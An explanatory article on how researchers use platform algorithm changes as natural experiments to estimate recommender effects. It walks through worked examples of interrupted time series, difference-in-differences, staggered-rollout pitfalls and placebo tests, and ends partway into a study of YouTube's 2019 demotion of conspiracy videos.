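# Natural experiments from platform algorithm changes: measuring how recommender systems affect users

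## What counts as a natural experiment on a platform

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees on a service such as YouTube, TikTok, Facebook or X (formerly Twitter). It usually scores each candidate post by predicting how likely the user is to like it, share it, comment on it or keep watching, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Facebook's score is a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, while YouTube's is based on predicted watch time. A post's position matters because few people reach the end of a feed. Instagram reported that its users in 2016 saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

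Regulators and social scientists want to know whether the way a platform orders its feed changes what people read, what they believe or how they feel. A platform can find out by giving randomly chosen users a different feed. Outsiders can rarely do this, so many of them wait for an event that changes what some people see, or what everyone sees from a certain date, and then measure what follows. Such a study is called a natural experiment.

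### Why the effects are hard to see

If a person's YouTube history fills up with far-right videos, we can't tell from the history alone whether the recommender suggested them unprompted, or whether the person searched for a few, watched them to the end, and was then recommended more.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes a feedback loop that makes it hard to isolate a recommender's effect on users. A user's preferences shape their past clicks, which shape the recommendations they see. The same preferences also shape what the user clicks next, and the platform retrains the system on those clicks. Preference is therefore a confounder, because it influences both the recommendations and the clicks and makes them move together even if neither affected the other.

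The feedback loop can also give interventions unintended effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) tested a "sleep reminder" that a short-video platform hoped would reduce late-night use in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Late-night engagement instead rose by 14.75%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. The reminder had changed users' behaviour, and the recommender had updated on that new behaviour.

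Two common ways of studying recommenders from outside are affected by this loop and have given different answers. In an audit, researchers use bots or volunteers who click by a fixed rule, and record what the platform offers. Audits of YouTube have found ideologically biased recommendations. In a panel study, researchers follow real people's viewing over months. Panel studies of YouTube found no average drift towards radical content. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, point out that neither method can determine how much bias the recommender causes. Panel data include what people clicked but not what YouTube offered them. An audit shows where clicking by a fixed rule leads, but researchers would also need to know where the same user would have gone without the recommendations.

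### Causal effects and counterfactuals

A commuter tries a new road and gets to work in 35 minutes. The new road's causal effect on that journey is the difference between 35 minutes and the time the old road would have taken that morning. The time on the old road is the counterfactual, meaning the outcome if the change had not happened. Nobody can observe it, because the commuter drove to work only once. Yesterday's journey on the old road is a fair substitute unless yesterday was a public holiday, and so is this morning's journey by a neighbour who took the old road and drives at about the same speed. Most designs researchers use on platforms refine one of these two comparisons, either with the same users before the change or with similar users who did not experience it.

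Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to try to estimate what people would have watched if they had simply followed YouTube's recommendations. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of 87,988 US desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from that history, so that YouTube received the same signals from all four. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three each followed a different rule, choosing the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video. On average, the rule-following bots watched less partisan material than the real person had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute the gap to the person's own preferences and conclude that the recommender, if anything, had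 a moderating influence.

That comparison is much better than a panel or an audit alone, but its scope is narrow. The real person's history may already include videos that YouTube recommended, and a bot that stops choosing differs from a person using YouTube without recommendations.

### Randomised, natural and quasi-experiments

In a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns treatments by lottery. Titiunik's *Natural Experiments* (2020) requires that the researcher design and carry out the assignment, know the probability of every possible allocation, and use a physical device that is unaffected by the participants' potential outcomes. Platforms run such lotteries on their own users. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had left on a reverse-chronological feed without personalisation. When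 someone other than the researcher runs a lottery with known odds, Titiunik calls it a randomised third-party experiment.

A natural experiment usually has no lottery, but usage varies. Titiunik found the term used in three incompatible ways: for a lottery that someone else ran, for an event that assigned people "as if" at random, and for almost any comparison between a treated and an untreated group. In Titiunik's own definition, an external factor leaves the assignment partly to chance, and the researcher neither controls the process nor knows the odds.

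This ignorance matters because an arbitrary process can still produce lopsided groups. Titiunik imagines choosing applicants by blowing a fan at a stack of paper forms and picking those that fall. Nobody plans who is chosen, but if the stack is in alphabetical order, the fan will mostly pick surnames from one end of the alphabet, and surnames are correlated with ethnicity and many other traits. A company that tries a new feed first in "a few small markets" can produce lopsided groups in the same way.

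The term "quasi-experiment" is used even more loosely. de Vocht, Katikireddi and colleagues (2021) report in *Conceptualising natural and quasi experiments in public health* that some authors use it as a synonym for natural experiment, while others also include trials in which researchers assign people without randomising. Still others reserve it for planned policies, as opposed to unplanned events. The label is therefore a poor guide to a study's quality, and readers can learn much more from how people came to be in each group.

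The most useful definition for platforms is the broad one that Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025) adopted for British research funders in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*. They define a natural experiment as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. De Vocht and colleagues add that the exposed group can be the whole population if the exposure begins at a well-defined moment. Many platform studies qualify only because of this addition, since a ranking change often reaches every user and researchers can only compare the days before it with the days after.

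### The events researchers use

Seven kinds of event come up repeatedly:

- Ranking change: the platform alters how it selects or orders items, as X did when it replaced hand-written rules with a model derived from Grok, the language model of its parent company xAI, in the code it released in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*.
- Policy update: the platform changes its rules on what it will promote, demote or remove, and the feed changes as a result.
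- Staged rollout: a new feed or feature reaches some countries, devices or accounts before others, which can serve as a comparison in the meantime.
- Legal order: a law, regulator or court makes a platform change its feed or offer an alternative, usually within one jurisdiction.
- Ban: a government blocks a service, so that use drops at a border and on a date.
- Outage: the service, or just its recommender, fails for some hours.
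- Surge in demand: something outside the platform, such as a lockdown or the closure of a rival, brings in many more people or many more hours of use.

These events can't all be used to study the same question. An outage or a ban usually takes away the whole service, including messages from friends, so it provides little evidence about ranking in particular. A surge changes who uses the platform but not the software. Only a ranking change, a policy update or a legal order aimed at the feed comes close to changing just the order of posts, and even then publicity may also affect behaviour. Craig and colleagues list other sources of natural experiments that have platform equivalents, including eligibility rules (a feature open only to accounts above a certain number of followers) and delivery errors (a bug that ranks the wrong posts for a week).

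### What an ideal event would look like

The Dutch famine of the Second World War is a model natural experiment in public health. The German authorities cut off food to the occupied west of the Netherlands, and supplies returned immediately after liberation. The rest of the country had enough to eat, as did the west before and after the famine. De Vocht and colleagues explain that exposure to the famine therefore depended only on when and where a person was born.

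In an ideal natural experiment on a platform, a ranking change would take full effect overnight, on a date outsiders can establish. The platform would make the change for reasons unrelated to what users were already doing, and the change would not reach a group of otherwise similar users. Real changes fall short on all of these counts.

The most basic problem is knowing when an algorithm changed. Outsiders do not see a company's design decisions or tests, so Malik and Pfeffer (2016), in *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data*, looked for breaks in the data around the arrival of a new feature. Small adjustments may also arrive daily, so that no single date separates one algorithm from the next. In January 2026, Elon Musk promised to publish X's recommendation code and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on what had changed (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*).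 A complete record of that kind would give researchers dates to work with.

Ranking changes that are independent of users' own trends may be harder to find, because platforms often change their rankings to fix existing problems. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, which led to many misleading thumbnails, so the company switched to watch time. A comparison of clickbait before and after the switch would start when the problem was bad enough for YouTube to act, and some of the later decline might have happened without the change.

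A change is less sharp when people see it coming. Publishers who hear that a platform will demote their kind of post may adjust weeks early, in which case the "before" period already includes part of their response. A worldwide change leaves no untouched group for comparison. If the change is limited to one country, users elsewhere can serve as that group, but their news and habits are different.

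A dated event still gives researchers a clear period before the change, which ordinary observational data lack. If two groups were already diverging in the months before the change, it cannot fully explain the difference between them. Titiunik counts this chance to catch a false assumption among the main advantages of natural experiments.

### From ranking to well-being

A ranking change can affect a person's mood or politics only through intermediate steps. The new ranking alters exposure, meaning what appears on the person's screen. Exposure alters behaviour, such as what the person watches, shares or follows. Exposure and behaviour together may alter attitudes or well-being. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes much the same sequence for YouTube, from the design of the recommender through viewing choices to political attitudes.

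Most studies measure one link in the chain from ranking to exposure to opinion. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used bots to record the videos they received, found a Republican skew, and modelled whether views, likes and similar figures could explain it. This is evidence about ranking and exposure, but it can't show whether the videos changed anyone's opinions because the viewers were bots.

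A change in ranking can affect how much users engage with posts without changing how they judge them. Chan and Saha (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 people the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's popular page. Posts lower down got about 40% less engagement, though participants rarely named position as a reason for their choices. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or good they judged the posts to be.

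Outside researchers often have to skip a link in the causal chain because they lack the data for it. Likes and shares are usually easier to obtain than view counts, but a post may have few likes because it didn't interest the people who saw it or because nobody saw it. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* had no view counts, so it could not separate how people reacted from what they had seen. To avoid this problem, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, recommend counting impressions (the number of times people saw an item), since users have little control over which posts appear. Engagement also doesn't measure satisfaction. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, call it at best an indirect proxy for the values that users profess.

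*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that significant ranking changes have typically moved broad outcome measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. Facebook had far more than that in 2018, when it surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interaction" ranking and compared them with a group it had held back from the change for six months. It found no difference in general well-being. That result doesn't show how much the new ranking changed what people saw and clicked.

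### The effect of a change and the effect of "the algorithm"

A study of an algorithm change estimates the effect of moving from one particular ranking to another, though news reports tend to turn such findings into claims about what "the algorithm" does. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Recommender Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect this way even for a platform's internal tests, as the change in outcomes under a new algorithm relative to the status quo.

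The measured effect of an algorithm can depend on which feed users start with. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among people who had been using the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may differ in other ways. But a researcher who could study only a switch-off would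 have found no comparable effect, and could easily have concluded that X's algorithm has no political influence.

No feed is a neutral baseline. Stray and colleagues suggest a chronological feed, a random selection or the previous version of the recommender, and say that none is universally correct. The choice of baseline also determines which differences between feeds contribute to the estimate. X's "For You" feed reorders posts and adds others from accounts the user does not follow, so comparing it with the "Following" feed measures the effect of the whole change in exposure and cannot isolate the effect of ranking, as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) acknowledges.

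A single platform's recommender combines several design choices. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) describes feeds along four dimensions: how far they favour active engagement over passive viewing, how narrowly they target, how much unfamiliar material they introduce and how strongly they prefer recent posts. An event may change only one of these. Measuring the effect of having a recommender at all would require a comparison with the same platform without one, where people would have followed different accounts for years and creators would have made different things. It is hard to say what TikTok would look like without a recommender, because its main feed barely depends on whom a user follows.

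The estimate also applies only to the period studied. Stray and colleagues report that users in some experiments took three to six months to adapt to a new algorithm, so a six-week study measures people who are still adjusting.

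## How an effect is calculated from a change

Suppose platform A changes its ranking at the end of week 10, and a researcher has an index of weekly use for the ten weeks before the change and the ten weeks after. Use of A rises by 1 a week, from 91 to 100 before the change and from 116 to 125 after it. Platform B does not change its ranking. Its use also rises by 1 a week, from 91 to 100 in the first ten weeks and from 106 to 115 in the next ten. These numbers are invented and much tidier than real ones, to make the calculation easy to follow.

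Average use of A was 95.5 before the change and 120.5 after it, a raw difference of 25. Not all of this can be attributed to the new ranking, because A was already growing by 1 a week. If that growth had continued, use would have risen from 101 to 110 over the second ten weeks. Actual use was 15 above this trend every week. Comparing A with its own trend therefore removes 10 points of existing growth from the raw difference.

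But B also rose 5 points above its own trend in week 11, perhaps because an election or bad weather drew people to both platforms. If A would have risen above its trend by the same amount without the new ranking, subtracting B's 5 points leaves an effect of 10 points.

| | Platform A | Platform B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, weeks 1–10 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| Mean, weeks 11–20 | 120.5 | 110.5 | 10 |
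| Raw difference in means | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Jump against own trend | 15 | 5 | 10 |

### Projecting a platform's own trend

The comparison of A with its own past is an interrupted time series. Researchers usually run it as a regression that fits one straight line before the change and another after it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard equation. With a later correction and an error term, it is:

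Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ + εₜ

- Yₜ is the outcome in period t, here the index of use.
- T is the time since the series began, and T₀ is the time at which the change takes effect (week 11).
- Xₜ is 0 before the change and 1 from T₀ onwards.
- β₀ is the level of the first line at T = 0.
- β₁ is the trend before the change, in points per week.
- β₂ is the jump, meaning the gap at T₀ between the new line and the old one carried forward.
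- β₃ is the change of slope.
- εₜ is the error, which covers everything else that moves the outcome in that period.

For platform A, β₀ is 90, β₁ is 1, β₂ is 15 and β₃ is 0. The counterfactual is the line β₀ + β₁T, extended past week 10.

The 2016 tutorial multiplied Xₜ by T instead of by T − T₀. Lopez Bernal and colleagues corrected this in 2020 because it could lead readers to misinterpret the coefficients. If A had jumped by 15 and then grown by 2 a week instead of 1, the older equation would give a β₂ of 4 instead of 15, because it measures the gap between the two lines at week 0, ten weeks before anything changed.

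β₂ and β₃ measure the effect of the ranking change only if the old line would have continued without it. The earlier trend must be regular enough to extend, no concurrent event can have moved the outcome, and users and creators can't have reacted in advance. The platform must also have gone on recording the outcome in the same way. If it starts counting a view after one second instead of three on the day it changes its ranking, views will jump even if nobody behaves differently. Seasons matter too, since ten weeks of summer are a poor guide to the ten weeks that follow. Researchers can add terms for the time of year, but they need a long enough series to estimate them.

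Researchers also have to decide what shape of effect to look for. A demotion of news posts might cause an immediate jump, while a feed that gradually changes whom people follow might cause a change in slope or a change after a lag. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the shape beforehand, based on what is known about the mechanism, because trying several shapes on the outcome data and keeping the best makes it more likely that a random fluctuation will be mistaken for an effect. They also recommend outcomes that respond quickly, which for smoking bans means heart attacks or smoking rates rather than lung cancer. By the same reasoning, the design is better suited to studying what appears in a feed than political attitudes that may take years to shift.

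### Subtracting a comparison group

Let A₀ and A₁ be the mean outcome on platform A before and after the change, and B₀ and B₁ the same means for platform B. The difference-in-differences estimate, written τ, is:

τ = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

With the invented numbers, the estimated effect is (120.5 − 95.5) − (110.5 − 95.5) = 25 − 15 = 10. This calculation doesn't require a fitted trend line, because it uses B's growth to estimate how much A would have grown without the change. The result is an average effect for A, and B's users might have responded differently to the same ranking.

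The main assumption is parallel trends, which means that without the change, group A's mean would have moved by the same amount as group B's. If A₁* is the mean A would have had after week 10 without the change, then A₁* − A₀ = B₁ − B₀. This gives A₁* = 95.5 + 15 = 110.5. The observed mean is 120.5, so the estimated effect is 10. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that the two groups may differ permanently in level, but whatever decides which group gets the change must be unrelated to how that group's outcome would have moved without it. A platform that changes its ranking to curb clickbait, as YouTube did, may violate this condition.

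The calculation depends on two further assumptions. The first is no anticipation, which means that A's outcome before week 11 does not already reflect the coming change. The second is no interference, which fails if A's new feed draws people away from B.

Parallel trends can also hold on one scale and fail on another. Suppose A has 100 users and B has 1,000, and both would have grown by 10% without the change. Their trends are parallel in percentage terms, but A would have gained 10 users and B 100. A researcher who compares raw counts would estimate that the change lost A 90 users, even if it had no effect.

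If the groups were already growing at different rates, the estimated effect can depend on how their trends are extrapolated. Suppose B had been gaining 2 a week instead of 1 and still jumped by 5 in week 11. The difference between its means would be 25, the same as A's, so the formula above would give an effect of 0. Comparing the two jumps would still give 10. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) treats the two calculations as resting on different assumptions about the gap between the groups. Ordinary parallel trends assumes the gap would have stayed constant without the change, while a higher-order version assumes it would have kept widening or narrowing as before. Data from before the change can show that the gap was widening or narrowing, but not that this would have continued.

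Researchers can weaken the assumption by requiring parallel trends only among similar users, such as people of the same age and country. They should use characteristics from before the change, because adjusting for something the change affects, such as hours spent on the new feed, would remove part of the effect they want to measure. Matching people on their earlier outcomes can also bias the estimate. If A's users are generally heavier users than B's, a close match on B will often be someone who had an unusually heavy month. That person's use will tend to fall afterwards, which will make it look as if A's new ranking increased use.

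### Event studies, synthetic controls and unknown dates

An event-study plot shows how an effect develops from period to period, which a single estimate cannot. The researcher plots how much the gap between the two groups in each period differs from the gap in the last period before the change. For A and B, the points lie at 0 up to week 10 and at 10 from week 11 on. The plot uses the same counterfactual as difference-in-differences, so it is also invalid when the parallel-trends assumption fails. Roth (2024) notes that readers find such a plot more convincing if it has a jump or kink close to the date of the change, because a steady drift between the groups could not explain one. An effect that builds slowly has no such kink and can be very hard to tell from drift.

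Synthetic control is useful when no single platform resembles A. The researcher takes several platforms that did not change and gives each a weight wⱼ, so that their weighted average follows A as closely as possible before the change. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For example, the best match for A might be 70% of B and 30% of another platform, C. After the change, the same weighted average, Σ wⱼYⱼₜ, is the counterfactual. The average can't exceed its highest member, so smaller platforms can't be combined to match use of the largest one. The average can also match a short history by luck, and the counterfactual will be wrong if a heavily weighted platform has a shock of its own after the change.

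Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, developed a more flexible method at Google and released it as the software package CausalImpact. It also uses series that the change did not affect, but combines them with the platform's own trend and seasons:

Yₜ = μₜ + γₜ + Σ bⱼxⱼₜ + εₜ

Here μₜ is the underlying level, which rises or falls by a slope that can drift, and γₜ is the seasonal pattern. Each xⱼₜ is a comparison series and bⱼ is its coefficient, which may be negative. To avoid relying on one choice of comparison series, the model uses a prior under which many coefficients are likely to be exactly zero, and averages over the combinations of series that the data from before the change support. It then simulates many ways the observed series could have continued without the change. Subtracting each simulation from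 the observed series gives a range of estimates for the effect.

That range widens the further ahead the forecast goes. In a simulation with a real effect, Brodersen and colleagues could no longer distinguish the cumulative effect from zero after about five months. The method fails if the change also affects the comparison series. For example, if an advertising campaign in the United States also raises sales in Canada, using Canada as a comparison makes the campaign look weaker than it was. The method also fails if something else alters the relationship between the series after the change.

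All of these methods need the date of the change. If the platform has not announced one, researchers can look for it with changepoint detection. The procedure tries each possible break in a series, fits a separate line to each side, and keeps the date that leaves the least error. A penalty for each extra break keeps it from splitting the series at every small fluctuation. In A's series, a break between weeks 10 and 11 leaves no error, and the earlier line can then be extended past the break to serve as a counterfactual. But B's series breaks at the same point, and B did not change its ranking. A changepoint may reflect an outage, a holiday or a new way of counting, and a gradual rollout may produce no clear break. An ordinary significance test on the jump is also misleading, because the researcher picked that date for having a large jump.

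### Why staged rollouts can mislead

When a new feed reaches countries at different times, researchers have usually estimated its effect with a two-way fixed-effects regression:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + φₜ + βDᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the outcome for country i in period t. The term αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between countries, and φₜ accounts for whatever affects all of them in the same period. Dᵢₜ is 1 if country i has the new feed in period t and 0 otherwise, β is the estimated effect, and εᵢₜ is the remaining error. With two groups, one rollout date and the same groups observed throughout, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate, but with several rollout dates it can have the wrong sign.

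In a second invented example, weekly use in two countries would stay at 100 without a new feed. The feed raises use by 2 in its first week and by 10 in its second. The first country gets the feed in week 2, so its use over three weeks is 100, 102 and 110. The second gets it in week 3, so its use is 100, 100 and 102. The regression gives β = −2, even though every effect is positive.

It does so because β is the average of two comparisons. Between weeks 1 and 2, the first country gains 2 and the second gains nothing, which gives +2. Between weeks 2 and 3, the second country gains 2 while the first gains 8, which gives −6. The second comparison uses the first country as the untreated group, although it already has the new feed and the effect there is still growing. Roth and colleagues report that econometricians call this a "forbidden comparison". It does not bias β if the effect is the same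 everywhere and constant from the first day. The effect of a new feed is unlikely to meet that condition if users take months to adapt.

Newer estimators leave these comparisons out. For each group of countries that got the feed at the same time, Callaway and Sant'Anna's method measures the change since the last period before the feed arrived. It then subtracts the change over the same periods in countries that still do not have the feed. The researcher averages the results using stated weights, such as the size of each group. In the example, the method finds the effect of 2 in week 2 and gives no estimate for week 3, when every country has the feed.

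*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) proposes an imputation estimator. The estimator fits αᵢ and φₜ using only observations without the new feed, predicts what the outcomes for the other observations would have been without it, and subtracts these predictions from the actual outcomes. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method measures change from the last period before the feed arrived, while imputation uses all the earlier periods. Roth and colleagues explain that the longer baseline can make estimates more precise, but that it worsens the bias if the groups' outcomes were slowly diverging.

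Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 staged-adoption analyses from 116 economics papers. Switching to a newer estimator reversed the sign of the estimated effect in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, depending on the estimator, but much of that was noise. Hull estimates that the probability of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign is only 0.7% to 2.4%.

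Business research seems more vulnerable. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same procedure to management and marketing studies and found reversals in 25.1% of comparisons with one estimator and 18.0% with the other. The disagreements were concentrated in a few papers, in designs where every unit was eventually treated, and in data where units enter and leave. Platform data often have the last two features, because a successful feed usually reaches everyone and users join and leave. Proserpio also points out that many studies of a single platform have only one date of change, which avoids the problem.

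### One platform and millions of posts

An estimated effect means little without some idea of how far off it could be. Ordinary formulas for uncertainty assume that each observation adds independent information, but daily platform use is autocorrelated, which means that a busy day usually follows another busy day. If the correlation between one day and the next is 0.8 and fades steadily after that, 100 days of data estimate an average about as precisely as 11 independent days would. A researcher who ignores this will report uncertainty intervals that are much too narrow. Accounting for it widens the intervals, which makes small effects harder to detect. In simulations in *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026), the chance of detecting a modest effect fell steeply as autocorrelation rose.

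A bigger difficulty is that a ranking change often affects only one platform. Suppose views per post have a standard deviation of 1,000 across posts, and events affecting the whole platform typically shift its average by 5. With a million posts, the variation between posts adds only about 1 to the uncertainty in the average (1,000 divided by the square root of a million). With 100 million posts, it adds 0.1. More posts don't reduce the platform-wide shift of 5, because it affects all of them together, so for this purpose the researcher has only one treated unit.

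*Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) shows that the usual calculation can badly underestimate the uncertainty of an effect when few units are treated. The true variance of a difference between two group means is σ₁²/N₁ + σ₀²/N₀, where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated units and σ₁² and σ₀² are the variances within each group. With only one treated unit, that unit's value is the group mean, so the standard method estimates σ₁² as zero and omits the most important source of error. In a simulation with 100 untreated units and no true effect, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time did so 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% of the time with five.

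Researchers can't learn how much platform A varies at random from a single change on it, so they have to get that information elsewhere. One way is to compare A's movement with those of other platforms over the same period and see whether A's is unusual. This works if A's random movements are like those of the others, which is doubtful when the platforms differ greatly in size. It also requires many comparison platforms. If A is ranked among N₀ untreated platforms, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) can't be below 1/(N₀ + 1), which is one half when B is the only comparison. Alvarez and colleagues therefore put the minimum at about 20 comparison units for a test at the 5% level.

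The alternative is to judge how unusual the jump is by comparing it with A's fluctuations before the change. This requires a long history and the assumption that A is no more volatile after the change than before. Statisticians have also devised tests for this situation. *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) presents one that allows variability to differ between groups in unknown ways. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) presents another, and notes that several existing tests depend on assumptions that can be strong in practice.

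### Placebo dates and placebo groups

Placebo tests let readers check whether the method finds a jump when nothing changed. The researcher pretends that A changed its ranking in, say, week 6 and runs the same analysis on weeks 1 to 10. The jump should be about zero, as it is in the invented data. With several years of data, a researcher can repeat this for hundreds of false dates and see how often a jump as big as the real one appears. If jumps of 15 appear every few months, the one in week 11 is weak evidence that the ranking change had an effect. Neighbouring false dates use nearly the same data, so 300 of them give much less information than 300 independent tests.

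In a placebo group test, the researcher applies the analysis to people or platforms that the change did not reach, where it should show no effect. The interrupted time series fails this test on Platform B, because it shows a jump of 5. A placebo outcome is one that the change should not affect. If a platform has changed only how it ranks news, for example, the number of private messages should stay on trend.

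A failed placebo test is usually more informative than a passed one, because it shows that the method produces false effects at least sometimes. Passing on every earlier date does not rule out a concurrent event that affected only A, and only in week 11.

### Why parallel histories are not enough

The most common check on difference-in-differences is a placebo test of whether the two groups were already diverging before the change. Researchers go ahead if they find no significant difference. Passing the test is reassuring, but it doesn't prove parallel trends, the assumption that the groups would have continued to move in parallel without the change. In an example that Roth and colleagues repeat from Kahn-Lang and Lang, the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Comparing their heights before and after that age could make it look as if bar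 mitzvahs, which boys have at 13, make them taller.

The test may also miss an existing difference between the groups. Suppose the groups are drifting apart at a steady rate, the change has no effect, and the estimates before and after it are equally precise. A drift that the test would detect half the time would then also produce a false effect half the time. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) found such weaknesses to be important in simulations modelled on papers in leading economics journals.

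Roth adds that selecting studies by whether they passed the test can distort the results. When a real drift goes undetected, it is often because chance error hid it, and the same error can carry over into the estimate of the effect. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* reports one set of simulations in which there was no true effect, but the groups drifted apart by 0.10 standard deviations per period. The analysis found a false effect in 71.7% of all runs and in 24.9% of the runs that passed the test. The test screened out many bad cases, but the error rate among the runs that passed was still about five times the intended 5%.

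One improvement is to assume that the earlier trends differ by more than some tolerable amount, and to pass the test only if the data show that the difference is smaller. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) describes tests of this kind. A small, noisy dataset that would pass the usual test fails these. But as *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) points out, such a test can't reveal a violation that begins after the change.

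Another approach is to calculate how large a violation of parallel trends would overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth's method, which Roth and colleagues describe, assumes that the violation after the change is at most M times the largest one seen before it. Suppose the gap between A and B changed by up to 4 points from one week to the next before week 11, and the estimate for week 11 is 10 points. Ignoring sampling error, the effect stays positive for any M below 2.5. A reader who thinks a violation three times as large as any in the earlier data is plausible therefore can't conclude from this estimate that the effect is positive.

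A second comparison platform can also give a range for the effect. Suppose platform C jumped by 2 in week 11 while B jumped by 5. If A would have jumped by between 2 and 5 without the new ranking, the ranking's effect is between 10 and 13.

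## Before-and-after studies of one platform and the events that coincide

A before-and-after study of one platform often has no comparison group that the algorithm change left unaffected, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the change from that of an election, a news story or another new feature. The severity of this problem depends largely on how much researchers know about what changed and when. They may have a date and a description of the change, or only a jump in the data.

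### Jumps in Facebook and Netflix data

Malik and Pfeffer analysed one change of each kind. Facebook introduced "People You May Know", a feature that recommends new friends, on 26 March 2008. Other researchers had collected dated friendship records from Facebook's New Orleans network that spanned that day. Before the launch, users in the data formed an average of 314 friendships a day. Malik and Pfeffer fitted one curve to the days before and another to the days after, and measured the gap between them on 26 March. The gap was 319 friendships a day when the curves followed the nearest weeks closely, and 201 when they smoothed over a longer period. The feature therefore seems to have raised the rate by 64% to 102%.

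The estimates may differ because the effect was strongest at the start. Malik and Pfeffer cite earlier research in which 60% of the additional friendships were between people who could have connected more than six months before. A feature that works through a backlog of old acquaintances will cause a burst of new friendships, which will look smaller when averaged over a longer period.

The new friendships also joined people with more friends in common. When two people who already share a friend become friends, they complete a triangle. Each new friendship completed about 6 triangles before the launch and nearly 10 after it, an increase that a tool recommending friends of friends would produce. This helps to rule out other causes, such as a wave of new users or a busy week on Facebook. Either would have raised the number of friendships, but there is no obvious reason why it would have made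 each friendship complete more triangles.

The cause of the jump in the Netflix data is much less clear. Netflix had released film ratings from 1999 to 2005 for a public competition to predict them, and one competitor, Yehuda Koren, noticed that the average rating rose abruptly in early 2004. Koren ruled out an influx of generous new users, because people who had been rating films all along also raised their scores. Better recommendations did not seem to explain the jump either, because Koren found that the matching of people to films they liked had improved smoothly. He guessed that Netflix had reworded its rating labels, for example from "superb movie" to "loved it". Malik and Pfeffer dated the jump to about 12 March 2004, but they found no public record of a change at that time, and Netflix did not reply to their enquiry.

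Average ratings rose by an estimated 0.12 points from 3.44, or 3% of the range from 1 to 5. If new labels caused the rise, viewers liked the films no more than before, and a researcher who credited the recommender would have mistaken a change in measurement for greater satisfaction.

Malik and Pfeffer also ran a placebo test by treating every other day as the date of the change. In the Netflix data, the only other dates that produced a jump were 10, 11 and 13 March. In the Facebook triangles, the jump appeared on seven consecutive days around the launch. They note that platforms often introduce features gradually, which could explain why the jumps appeared on more than one date. The test makes a chance fluctuation an unlikely explanation, although Malik and Pfeffer reported only the amounts of smoothing that performed well on it. With much lighter or heavier smoothing, the method found many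 jumps in the Netflix data that were probably not real.

### YouTube's demotion of conspiracy videos

On 25 January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those claiming the earth is flat. The videos would stay on the site. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2021) studied whether people then shared such videos less on Twitter and Reddit. The study counted links to YouTube in a 1% sample of tweets and a large archive of Reddit posts from 1 October 2018 to 31 May 2019, about four months on each side of the announcement.

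YouTube does not disclose which videos it demotes, so Buntain and colleagues assembled three sets of likely candidates:

- Conspiracy videos: 6,752 videos that Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, had identified with a text classifier.
- Conspiracy channels: about 85,800 videos from 80 channels that had each produced at least 15 of those conspiracy videos.
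- Alternative channels: 40,764 videos from 69 politically extreme channels that earlier research had named the "Alternative Influence Network".

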